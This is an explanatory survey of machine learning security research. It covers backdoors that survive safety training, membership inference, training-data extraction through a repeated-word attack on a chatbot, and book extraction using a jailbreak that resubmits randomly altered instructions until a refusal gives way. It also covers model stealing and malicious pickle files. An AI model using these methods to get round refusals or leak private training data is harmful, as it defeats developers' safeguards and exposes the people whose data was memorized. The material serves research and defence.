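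Training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. In the English-to-German experiment, the attack slowly became less reliable over at least 1,700 further steps, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. But Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that planted behaviour can survive safety training, which is meant to remove harmful behaviour, and was more likely to survive in larger models. They planted the behaviour after the first round of training, so the result does not directly apply to poisoned web pages. Zhang and colleagues poisoned the first round itself, and their gibberish backdoors survived two common kinds of later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, though they trained the larger models on less text than a developer normally would. Nobody in this line of work has yet shown the whole attack, from a few hundred poisoned pages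 to a misbehaving commercial model.

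## Leaked training data and copied models (2019 to 2026)

Attackers can also extract a model's training data or copy the model itself. Most of these attacks need only an ordinary customer's access, and they matter most when the training data is private or the model was expensive to build.

### Working out who was in the data

Membership inference exposes less than the other attacks, because the attacker already has the record and learns only whether it was in the training data. This can still reveal a diagnosis if a hospital trained the model only on patients with one disease.

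Membership inference attacks work because models tend to be more confident about their own training examples than about new ones. To learn what this extra confidence looks like without seeing the target's training data, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, built shadow models that imitate the target, training them on similar data with the same commercial service. They knew which records each shadow model had been trained on, so they could query it with records from inside and outside its training set and train another classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart. They then applied this classifier to the target's answers.

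The attack had a median accuracy of 94% against models trained on 10,000 shopping records with Google's service, and 74% against those trained with Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy against Google's service was still 90% when the shadow models were trained only on synthetic records. On hospital discharge records from Texas, it was right more than 70% of the time.

Simpler attacks did nearly as well as Shokri and colleagues' attack. *ML-Leaks* (2018) used a single shadow model. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) describes an attack that needs no shadow models and came close in accuracy. It labels a record as training data whenever the target model's loss on that record is below a fixed threshold.

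### Why average accuracy misleads

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They ran the threshold attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using equal numbers of members and non-members, and it was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack is most confident that it has found members, it was right only 48% of the time. Its success came from correctly identifying non-members, including all of the 1% of images with the highest loss. That is of little use to an attacker, since most people are not in any given dataset.

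The researchers recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attack identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it mislabels as members). The table below shows why, using a hypothetical attacker who tests 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in a medical study. The first row shows an attack that is right 60% of the time for both members and non-members. The other two use rates that Carlini and colleagues achieved with their attack on CIFAR-10.

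| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Members found | Non-members accused | Chance that an accused person is a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 600 | 39,600 | 1.5% |
| 8.4% | 0.1% | 84 | 99 | 46% |
| 2.2% | 0.001% | 22 | 1 | 96% |

The first attack finds the most members, but it also wrongly labels almost 40,000 other people as members. Although the last one finds only 22 of the 1,000 members, those 22 have lost their privacy.

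### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' attack, LiRA, uses a separate standard for each record to judge whether a model trained on it. A classifier may be very confident about a typical photograph of a horse whether or not it trained on that photograph, so high confidence doesn't show that it did. High confidence about an unusual photograph is much stronger evidence. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that early attacks used one threshold for every record, and that setting a separate threshold for each makes them far stronger.

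The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record in question and half without it. For each one, the attacker takes the confidence p that the model assigns to the correct label and converts it to a scale on which the values roughly follow a normal curve:

φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The attacker then computes the mean μ and variance σ² of these values for each half, queries the target once to get its value φ_obs, and calculates

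Λ = N(φ_obs; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ_obs; μ_out, σ²_out)

where N(z; μ, σ²) is the height of the normal curve at z. A large Λ means that the target behaves like models that trained on the record.

Suppose the target is 99.5% confident, which gives φ_obs ≈ 5.3, and every σ is 1. For an unusual photograph, the shadow models' φ might average 5 if they trained on it and 2 if they did not. Λ is then about 217, which is strong evidence of membership. For a typical photograph, the averages might be 5.5 and 5. Λ is then about 1.02, which is almost no evidence, although the target is equally confident in both cases.

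The table compares LiRA with earlier attacks in the same tests.

| Attack | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Same, CIFAR-100 | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Same, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold on the loss | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 78.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues' shadow models | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| Judging only unusual records | 2.2% | 4.7% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
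| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% | 82.6% |

The attack that judges only unusual records has the worst average accuracy but beats the first two at low false-positive rates. LiRA used 256 shadow models in this comparison. At about six minutes each, training them takes roughly 26 hours of computing, which is practical for small photographs but not for much larger models or datasets.

#### A less favourable retest

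Overfitting made LiRA's targets unusually easy to attack. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, rebuilt the CIFAR-10 setup and found that the model's average loss was 71 times higher on test images than on training images, although it classified 93.6% of the test images correctly. They then added standard measures against overfitting, such as more varied alterations of the training images. In a third version, they started from a model already trained on a much larger set of photographs.

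| CIFAR-10 model | Test accuracy | Test loss ÷ training loss | LiRA's true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| With measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| Also starting from a pretrained model | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |

The model became more accurate and leaked less. The twentyfold drop in the last column slightly overstates the improvement, because a variant of LiRA that assumes the same variance for every record did better against the improved models, with 3.5% and 0.8%. The drop is about twelvefold when the best attack in each case is compared.

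Researchers usually set the attack's decision threshold using records they know were in or out of the target's training data, which a real attacker cannot do. Jebreel and Sánchez also tested LiRA with thresholds taken from shadow models. When one record in ten came from the training data, on average 91% of the records LiRA flagged for the second model were correct, and 71% for the third. When one in a hundred did, the figure for the second model fell to 67%. The list of flagged records also changed a good deal when the researchers repeated the training. Being on such a list would be weak evidence in court, but a list of names that is two-thirds correct is still a serious leak from a medical study.

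### The dispute over language models

LiRA needs many copies of the target model, and most researchers cannot train even one copy of a large language model. Many papers therefore used attacks that take less computation and need no copies, and some reported high success rates.

The problem was how they chose the non-members. A developer may have trained on much of the public web, so it is hard to find text that was certainly not in the training data. One solution was to use text written after training ended, but then a test can tell the two groups apart by date. A program that looked for mentions of recent events would do well without querying the model. Differences in topic or source cause the same problem.

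*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) drew training documents (members) and other documents (non-members) from the same sources, and found that existing attacks were barely better than guessing in most cases. It traced several earlier successes to differences in date between the two groups. The paper says the task is hard because a large model sees most documents only once or a few times among an enormous number of others, and because many non-members share long passages with members. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) cites a review by Meeus and colleagues that likewise found many papers on these attacks relied on weak or flawed tests, a problem in other parts of the field as well.

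This left open whether the task was impossible or the attacks were too weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran LiRA, a stronger but more compute-intensive attack, on language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained the reference copies on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack worked, but in practical settings its AUC (how often it ranks a random member above a random non-member) stayed below 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

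The positions are now fairly close. People who think the attacks work accept that members and non-members must come from the same period and sources, and that even an attack using a lot of compute has limited success. The sceptics' results came from attacks that used little compute on typical documents, so a strong attack could still do somewhat better than guessing. AUC is also an average, and LiRA's inventors had warned against judging privacy by averages. A model could reveal almost nothing about most documents and still reveal a few completely. A billion parameters is also small for a language model, so these experiments do not establish how much the largest ones leak.

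### Getting the text itself

Training-data extraction looks for those few documents. The attacker doesn't need to have the record already, because the model supplies it.

#### GPT-2

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) studied GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. Many people thought such models would not leak training data because they hardly overfit. GPT-2's average loss was only about 10% lower on its training text than on new text.

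The researchers generated 600,000 passages from GPT-2. They gave it no starting text for a third of them, made the first words more random for another third, and supplied a few words from a web page for the rest. Picking out memorized passages by their low perplexity worked badly, because text that repeats one phrase also has low perplexity. Among the passages generated without starting text, only 9 of 100 picked this way were memorized.

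Comparing GPT-2 with a file-compression program worked much better. A repeated phrase is easy to predict, but it also compresses well. A long random-looking web address doesn't compress, so if GPT-2 can predict it, it was probably in the training data. In the best case, 67 of 100 passages chosen by this comparison were memorized.

The researchers picked 1,800 candidates using six such measures, searched for them online and asked OpenAI to check them against the training data. They confirmed that 604 came from that data. Most were text such as news headlines, error logs and software licences, but 46 contained the names of people who were not in the news, and 16 had contact details of private individuals. Some of the extracted text appeared in only one document in the training set.

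#### A commercial chatbot

Those 604 examples were a tiny part of GPT-2's training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) suspected that earlier attacks had recovered far more than anyone had been able to verify by hand. They automated the check by collecting nine terabytes of web text and searching it for exact matches with model output of at least 50 tokens. To check that matches this long do not happen by chance, they compared the collected text with news articles written later and found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations.

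For most of the models the researchers tested, including ones from Meta and Mistral, such copies made up between 0.1% and 1.5% of the output. ChatGPT, then running on gpt-3.5-turbo, seemed much safer, because only 0.02% of its output matched when they tried the old method.

They then found that if they asked the chatbot to repeat a single word endlessly, it eventually stopped and produced unrelated text, some of it copied from the training data. They suspected that long repetition affects the model like the marker that separates documents during training, causing it to start a new document. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained real, memorized details such as phone numbers and email addresses.

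These figures are probably too low, because the researchers found 150 of 494 outputs when they searched the web by hand, while their nine-terabyte dataset contained only 70. Their estimate that the model had memorized about a gigabyte of text is much less certain, because it assumes the results would have kept growing as they did for a different model.

The chatbot's memorization was also hard to detect with ordinary tests. The researchers took 1,000 passages that they had already extracted and gave the chatbot all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them, while a closely related model without the chat training completed 75%. The chat training had hidden the memorized text without removing it, so a developer who tested only the finished chatbot could have concluded that it had memorized little. The repetition attack did not work on any other commercial model the researchers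 tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

#### Whole books

Researchers can use long copyrighted books to test how much text a model can reproduce, although leaking these books reveals no secrets. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 70B, whose parameters Meta has published. The model reproduced some entire books almost word for word when given a short opening passage to continue.

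Commercial systems have refusals and filters meant to stop them from reproducing training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these systems in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the first words of a book and told it to continue the text exactly. If it did, they kept asking for more until it refused, reached the end or used up the budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. For the other two, the researchers used a simple jailbreak that resubmits the instruction with random changes to spelling, capitals and word order until one version gets through. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, counting only long passages that match almost exactly.

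| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Each result comes from a single run, with different settings for each model, so the results can't be used to rank the models by safety. They are also not typical of other books, because the researchers mostly chose books that Llama was already known to have memorized. Most attempts on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text, but the researchers extracted nearly all of two copyrighted books and two older ones from Claude.

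The result matters in court because, as Ahmed and colleagues point out, judges in two American cases noted that the plaintiffs had not shown the models reproducing substantial parts of their work. A German court had found that both a model's output and the text memorized inside it can be infringing copies, but that ruling was under appeal when the paper came out.

### Copying a model through its answers

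An attacker may want the model rather than its data. For a simple model, a few queries are enough to copy it exactly. A logistic regression classifier, one of the most common kinds, computes its confidence p from the inputs x₁ to x_n like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_nx_n + b

If the attacker submits all zeros, the right-hand side is b. Setting x₁ to 1 and the rest to 0 gives w₁ + b, and repeating this for each of the other inputs gives the remaining weights. A classifier with 1,000 inputs therefore takes 1,001 queries to copy, as long as the interface returns precise confidence scores and accepts such inputs.

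This doesn't work on large neural networks, because they have too many parameters, combined in too complicated a way. The attacker can instead collect the target's answers to many questions and train a new model to give the same answers. Researchers call this distillation, and developers routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The copy imitates the target on the kinds of question the attacker asked, but its parameters are different and it may do badly on other kinds. Copying can still save a competitor much of the cost of writing and checking training examples.

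In 2026 AI laboratories alleged that others had run large-scale campaigns of this kind against their models. Outsiders cannot easily check these claims, because most of the evidence is in the accuser's own records of accounts and queries. A large number of queries could come from a company testing the model or building a product on it, so to show that copying took place, an accuser also needs evidence of how the answers were used.

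#### Recovering the last layer

In 2024 researchers showed that a customer could recover one part of a commercial language model exactly. The paper is *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and Carlini's *List of Publications* summarises its results. The attack relies on a bottleneck at the end of the model. Just before it chooses a token, the model has a list h of perhaps 1,000 or 2,000 numbers. It multiplies h by a fixed matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, of which there may be 50,000:

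scores = W · h

The 50,000 scores depend on far fewer numbers. For example, if the vocabulary had three tokens and h were a list of two numbers, each answer would be a point in three-dimensional space. All the points would lie on one plane through the origin, because each answer is a combination of W's two columns. Someone who plotted enough answers would see the plane and could conclude that h has two numbers.

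The attacker does the same with thousands of dimensions. They collect the scores for more prompts than there could be numbers in h, put them side by side in a table and compute its rank, the number of independent directions in it. The rank equals the length of h, also called the hidden dimension. The directions reveal W, but only up to an unknown change of coordinates A, since W · h = (WA) · (A⁻¹h) and the attacker sees only the product.

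The attack cost less than $20 to recover this matrix for two of OpenAI's smaller models, Ada and Babbage, and showed that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. It also found the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the researchers estimated that recovering that model's full matrix would cost under $2,000. The attack recovers only one layer, which isn't enough to copy a model, and it doesn't extend to earlier layers, where the relationship is no longer linear. But it was the first to extract exact parameters from a commercial language model, and OpenAI had published none of the information it recovered.

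The attack depends on how many token scores the interface reveals. An interface that shows only the few most likely tokens hides most scores, but customers who can raise the scores of chosen tokens can bring any token into view, then subtract the amount they added to find its original score.

#### Listening to the hardware

An attacker who can get close to the chip can recover a model's weights even if the interface returns nothing useful. The chip's power use and radio emissions depend slightly on the numbers it is processing. To find one weight, the attacker feeds in known inputs and records the power use as the chip multiplies each input by the weight. The attacker then calculates how the power should have varied for each possible value of the weight, keeps the value that best fits the measurements, and repeats the process for the next weight.

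Attacks that need physical access to the hardware are much more practical against a camera or other device that the attacker can buy and take apart than against a model in a guarded data centre. Zhang reports that Horváth and colleagues found that such attacks work in laboratories with fairly accessible equipment, while defences may require redesigned chips or added noise. Zhang also cites a review by Nayan and colleagues, who knew of no industry defences against several types of model extraction. Companies may have secret defences, so the review shows only that outsiders cannot assess them.

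### What the developer can do

#### Showing less

The easiest defence is to return less information. Shokri and colleagues tested rounding the confidence scores and returning only the top few labels. This also makes it harder to copy a model exactly, but does little against distillation, which can work from the answers alone.

A developer can defend against extraction by blocking any output that matches the training data. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2023) describes a filter that stopped every exact copy, but users could still get the memorized content by asking for it in a slightly different style.

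Such a filter can even leak secrets that the model never memorized. If an attacker gets the model to write out a guess and the filter blocks it, the guess must have been in the training data. A 64-character key with 16 possible values per character is too long to guess all at once. But if the filter reacts to partial matches, the attacker can find the key one character at a time, with at most 16 × 64 = 1,024 guesses. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes attacks that exploit such filters to recover private keys exactly.

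#### Removing duplicates

Models are more likely to memorize text that appears many times in their training data, so developers remove duplicates before training. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recommended this after the GPT-2 experiment but warned that it would not stop every attack. Nasr and colleagues later compared two versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. From a billion tokens of output, they extracted 1.28 million different memorized sequences from the ordinary version and 1.31 million from the version trained on deduplicated data. They attribute the lack of improvement to the deduplication method, which removed duplicate documents but left passages that appear in several different documents, so the result is weak evidence about more thorough removal.

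#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these defences that comes with a proof. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

No single record may change the probability of any outcome by more than a factor of e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. If ε and δ were both 0, the model would learn nothing from anyone's record.

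The definition directly limits membership inference. Whatever the attacker does,

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and ignoring δ, an ε of 1 means that no attack can find more than 0.27% of members. With ε = 3 the limit is 2%. With ε = 8 the formula gives 298%, so the proof guarantees no protection at this false-positive rate, though the model may still resist known attacks. Jebreel and Sánchez consider only values of ε up to 1 meaningful.

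The usual method modifies ordinary training. At each step, the developer computes the gradient for each record separately, shrinks any that exceed a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. Limiting the size caps the influence of any one record, and the noise hides the influence that remains. Both make the model less accurate, especially on rare cases, because a pattern that appears in only a few records is hard to distinguish from the noise. Training also takes longer, which is a serious drawback for language models because their developers are already limited by computing costs.

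Jebreel and Sánchez argue that ordinary measures against overfitting offer a better trade-off, because they reduce leakage and can improve accuracy. But these measures don't guarantee protection for the unusual records that are most at risk, and other simple substitutes have failed. An award-winning 2022 paper claimed that training on a small synthetic summary of a dataset protects privacy. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr replied that the evidence was flawed and that differentially private training gave both higher accuracy and better protection from membership inference.

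Bugs can also break the guarantee of differential privacy. Researchers who tested differentially private training programs with simulated attacks found some that earlier checks had missed. Removing duplicates before training can break the guarantee too, because the proof assumes that adding one record changes the training set by only that record. If the developer deletes all records that closely resemble each other, adding one record can cause several others to be deleted.

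Developers often reduce the accuracy lost to differential privacy by starting with a model trained on public web data and applying differential privacy only when they train it further on private records. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini objected in 2024 to calling the result "private", because the guarantee covers only the later records and the web pages contain personal information too.

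## Industry and government catalogues, and flaws around the model (2020 to 2026)

By the end of 2019 researchers had written more than a thousand papers on fooling machine learning models, but few of the organizations that used such models had acted on this research. *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) describes a Microsoft team's interviews at 28 organizations, most of them large and in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government. Only three said they secured their machine learning systems, 22 said they did not, and three government bodies gave no clear answer.

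Five of the 28 organizations had working knowledge of the attacks, and six were willing to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst worried far more about phishing emails and malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that the large companies behind free software such as TensorFlow and PyTorch had already hardened it against these attacks. Ten organizations rented machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to handle robustness.

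The team also asked each organization which attack would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning, six model theft, four reconstruction of the training data, four backdoors and three membership inference. Only two chose adversarial examples, the subject of most of the research. (These add up to 29, so one of the counts must be wrong.) Kumar and colleagues suggest that people feared poisoning because they remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was posting abuse within a day. Nobody chose flaws in the software that models depend on, although several of the best-documented attacks of the following years exploited such flaws.

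### What later surveys found

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had got around their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Two of the five reported image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Another reported that workers hired to label training data had stalled or sabotaged the labelling because they feared that automation would replace them. The answers outside those five were too vague to classify or described data breaches, botnets and other ordinary attacks. Two respondents had lost computing resources to intruders, including one whose company had been hit "pretty hard" by crypto-miners, programs that use someone else's computers to earn cryptocurrency.

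The researchers included a made-up attack to check whether respondents would call every threat serious, and respondents rated it less relevant than the real ones. The most common reason respondents gave for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders could not reach their training data, which is sensible if true.

In a much smaller survey, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, 2026) found that professionals with a security education were more concerned about these attacks, but found no clear link between concern and an education in machine learning. They had only 12 respondents and ran six such tests, so the difference could be due to chance.

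Companies have since set up more formal programmes, according to their managers. In a 2026 survey, SANS, a security training organization, asked security leaders and practitioners the same question, and 50% of leaders reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners. Surveying people at different companies could explain some of the gap, but if practitioners don't know about their company's programme, it is unlikely to stop many attacks.

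### How much access outsiders really get

A company's exposure depends on the access it gives outsiders, which practitioners can report more reliably than attacks they may not have noticed. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners about this access between April and July 2023. Of these, 32.8% let outsiders send inputs and see the outputs, and a quarter gave no access. Only 4.1% gave outsiders both the model and control of its inputs, which a white-box attack requires.

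The researchers then compared the number of queries that companies allow with the number that published attacks need.

| Queries an outsider can send | Practitioners | Papers on black-box evasion | Papers on copying models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – | 10 |
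| No limit | 15.6% | – | – |

The other 19.1% gave no answer. Grosse and colleagues correctly conclude that researchers concentrate on query numbers that are rare in practice. This matters less than it seems, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on every system that allows more. At most about 29% of the systems allow at least 500 queries, while an attack that needed only a handful would work on up to 44%. Attacks that need fewer queries would therefore extend the threat considerably, though those that need 500 also matter.

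The mismatch was larger for poisoning. Of the 16 papers compared, 13 assumed that an attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed even more. Only 6.6% of practitioners said that outsiders could reach their training data. But about 17% of those who kept it closed had taken more than half of it from public sources, where an attacker could alter it before the company collected it. Later research came closer to practice by finding that 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, which makes the large percentages in the older papers unnecessary.

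The survey is already dated in that it provides little evidence about today's chatbots, which accept questions from anyone with an account. The researchers left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, and more than half of the remaining respondents had models with at most 1,000 input features.

### Attackers who guess

Real attackers who have been caught have used different methods from those in the papers. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no case that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also worked with a security company on the phishing study that Vassilev and colleagues describe. The company's detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most of these simply looked different from anything in its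 training data, and the evasion methods the researchers did find were decades old.

*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) is based on 15 interviews. One practitioner described ordinary criminals who committed fraud through gaps in an AI system and had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning.

Real systems also contain more than a model. Facebook's spam filter, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The outer layers block attacks at scale, such as thousands of test messages, so relatively few messages reach the innermost layer, which uses deep learning. The filter also delays its response and bases its decision on several layers, so an attacker has trouble telling which one blocked a message. An attack that fools the deep learning model on its own would still have to get past the outer layers.

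Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, but this leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their own knowledge of phishing. A criminal might well prefer the third-placed team's method, which took less time despite needing almost twice as many queries. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on attacks and defences from the four leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021, and found that only three gave any cost in money and none counted human effort.

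#### What the lack of reports can show

An absence of reported attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare if nobody is looking for them. Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers had no means of detecting an attack on a model. Grosse and colleagues asked their 271 practitioners to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they would be to notice one, but discarded the answers because they were so evenly spread around 50. The queries an attacker sends to copy a model, or to test whether particular data was used to train it, look like ordinary ones. A company that did notice an attack would have little reason to tell the public.

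The incident database is also a poor source for finding attacks that go unnoticed. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), volunteers contribute to it and it covers a wide range of harms, including discrimination and misinformation. The phishing samples have a different bias because they include only pages the detector was uncertain about, which would exclude any page it misclassified with confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

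Their economic argument is stronger than their search for incidents. Attackers who can succeed by blurring a logo have no reason to build a stand-in model and compute gradients, whether or not anyone is looking for such attacks. This holds only while simple methods work and sophisticated ones remain difficult. If someone packages a difficult attack as an easy tool, later attackers can use it with almost no effort.

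### Catalogues of techniques and risks

Traditional security teams use shared lists of known attacks. One of the most widely used is ATT&CK, which is run by MITRE, an American non-profit that manages research centres for the government. It lists the steps that real intruders take, with examples and advice on detecting them. Kumar and colleagues wanted researchers to register attacks on machine learning there too. Later in 2020, MITRE, Microsoft and others published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which had 16 threat categories, according to Dark Reading's *Expect an Increase in Attacks on AI Systems*. In 2021 MITRE developed it into a separate catalogue called ATLAS.

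ATLAS divides an attack into tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, the ways of achieving them. In one of its case studies, an email filter made by Proofpoint wrote its spam scores into the hidden headers of the emails it processed. Two researchers collected these scores, trained a copy of the filter on them, and used the copy to find words that would improve an email's score. In ATLAS's terms, they gathered information, built a stand-in model, crafted an input and evaded the real filter. A defender can look for each step separately, and could have stopped this attack early by removing the scores from the headers.

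OWASP, a non-profit organization best known for its list of common flaws in web applications, published a list of ten risks for products built on language models in 2023. It added a similar list for agents in December 2025. The categories that Shahin and Alsmadi (2026), in *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, use are:

- prompt injection
- disclosure of sensitive information
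- supply chain vulnerabilities
- data poisoning
- improper handling of the model's output
- excessive agency (giving the model more power than it needs)
- leaks of the operator's hidden instructions
- weaknesses in the databases that a model searches
- misinformation
- unbounded consumption of resources

These categories are useful as a checklist for teams, but they do not make good test scores. Shahin and Alsmadi wrote ten hostile prompts for each category and asked ten models whether each prompt was safe. The best model flagged 76% of them, and two models flagged none. But since all 100 prompts were hostile, a model that answered "unsafe" to everything would have scored 100%. The test also measures whether a model recognizes a description of a threat, whereas a supply chain vulnerability depends on where a company gets its files, which the model's answers cannot reveal.

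### A software bug and a model weakness in the CVE register

The CVE register, which MITRE has run since 1999, lists individual flaws in specific products. Kumar and colleagues asked researchers to register weaknesses in machine learning there or somewhere similar, so that every affected company would hear about them.

CVE-2020-0674 is a bug in Internet Explorer that let a malicious web page run code on a visitor's computer. The CVE number gave everyone a common name for the bug, and its severity score under a standard formula was 7.5 out of 10. Microsoft released a patch in February 2020. From then on, an administrator could tell whether a computer was exposed by checking for the patch, and anyone with a working attack could confirm that the patch stopped it.

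Proofpoint's filter has an entry too, CVE-2019-20634, but for a different kind of flaw. The wrong scores came from no faulty line of code but from the model having learned to associate certain words with harmless mail, which is what a spam filter is supposed to do. The entry lists the product as vulnerable up to 8 September 2019, where a software entry would normally give a version number. Proofpoint could make the filter harder to copy by hiding the scores, but the filter would still judge email the same way, and an attacker could still send test messages and see which ones arrived.

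Kumar and colleagues note that retraining the model may not remove the weakness either, because attacks often transfer from one model to another. They also saw no agreed way to confirm that a "patched" model performs as well as before.

Language models add another difficulty because they usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. In an invented example, retraining reduces the success rate of a forbidden request from 30% to 0.5%. A tester who tries it 100 times has a 61% chance of seeing no successes and might report that the problem is fixed. An attacker who tries it 500 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The request now succeeds about 98% less often, but the register cannot record a partial repair.

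This is why most CVE entries related to AI describe ordinary bugs in the surrounding software, although since 2023 some companies have also registered prompt injection flaws in particular products. This is also why counts of "AI vulnerabilities" are hard to interpret. The register does not label entries as AI-related, so counting them requires searching for words such as "TensorFlow" or "language model", and the total depends heavily on the words chosen. A high count for one developer may mean only that it looks for bugs carefully and reports them.

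Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, have a similar problem of scope. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* compares AI companies' disclosure policies with 320 incidents at 47 of those companies and with 359 papers from security conferences. A company might exclude misuse for the reason quoted in the title, arguing that the risk comes from the feature itself and so there is no bug to pay for. That may be a reasonable way to limit bounty spending, but it makes bounties, like CVE entries, more likely to cover flaws that an engineer can fix.

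#### Reporting the incident instead

Some researchers have proposed recording attacks as well as flaws. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) argues that organizations had no guidance on how to describe AI security incidents, although laws such as the EU's AI Act increasingly require them to report such incidents. Its reporting scheme records incidents and vulnerabilities separately because one vulnerability can cause several incidents and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities. The European standards body ETSI adopted the scheme as the basis for a reporting standard.

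*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends additional logs for agents, covering what an agent reads from and writes to its memory, which tasks it hands to other agents, and what messages they exchange. The memory log would help an investigator trace an action back to a note that an attacker planted in the agent's memory.

### Ordinary flaws around the model

An attacker who can take over the computer running a model does not need to fool the model. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, nearly nine in ten practitioners used open-source code, and almost half started from a model someone else had trained. Either could give an intruder a way in. Even well-run commercial platforms offer little protection against a stolen password. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) cites work by IBM's X-Force team showing that an attacker with valid login details could poison training data or steal models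 on services including Azure Machine Learning and Google's Vertex AI.

#### Model files that run programs

Many PyTorch models use pickle, a Python file format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can call other functions, including ones that run commands on the computer. A victim only has to load the file, and the model may then work normally. People tend to treat a downloaded model as data rather than code because it is mostly a long list of numbers.

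In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 such files on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. At least one opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the victim's computer. Some of the files may have been researchers' experiments, and JFrog sells tools for finding them, so the count is weak evidence of how many real attacks took place. A fairly simple remedy is a newer format, safetensors, which stores a model's numbers and their labels with no instructions to execute. Hugging Face also scans uploaded pickle files for dangerous commands, but scanners can miss disguised ones.

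#### A safe mode that was not safe

PyTorch also had an optional setting, recommended in standard safety advice, that was supposed to load only the numbers from a pickle file. In April 2025 its developers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a bug in every version up to 2.5.1 that let a specially made file run code even with this setting on. Version 2.6 fixed the bug and turned the setting on by default.

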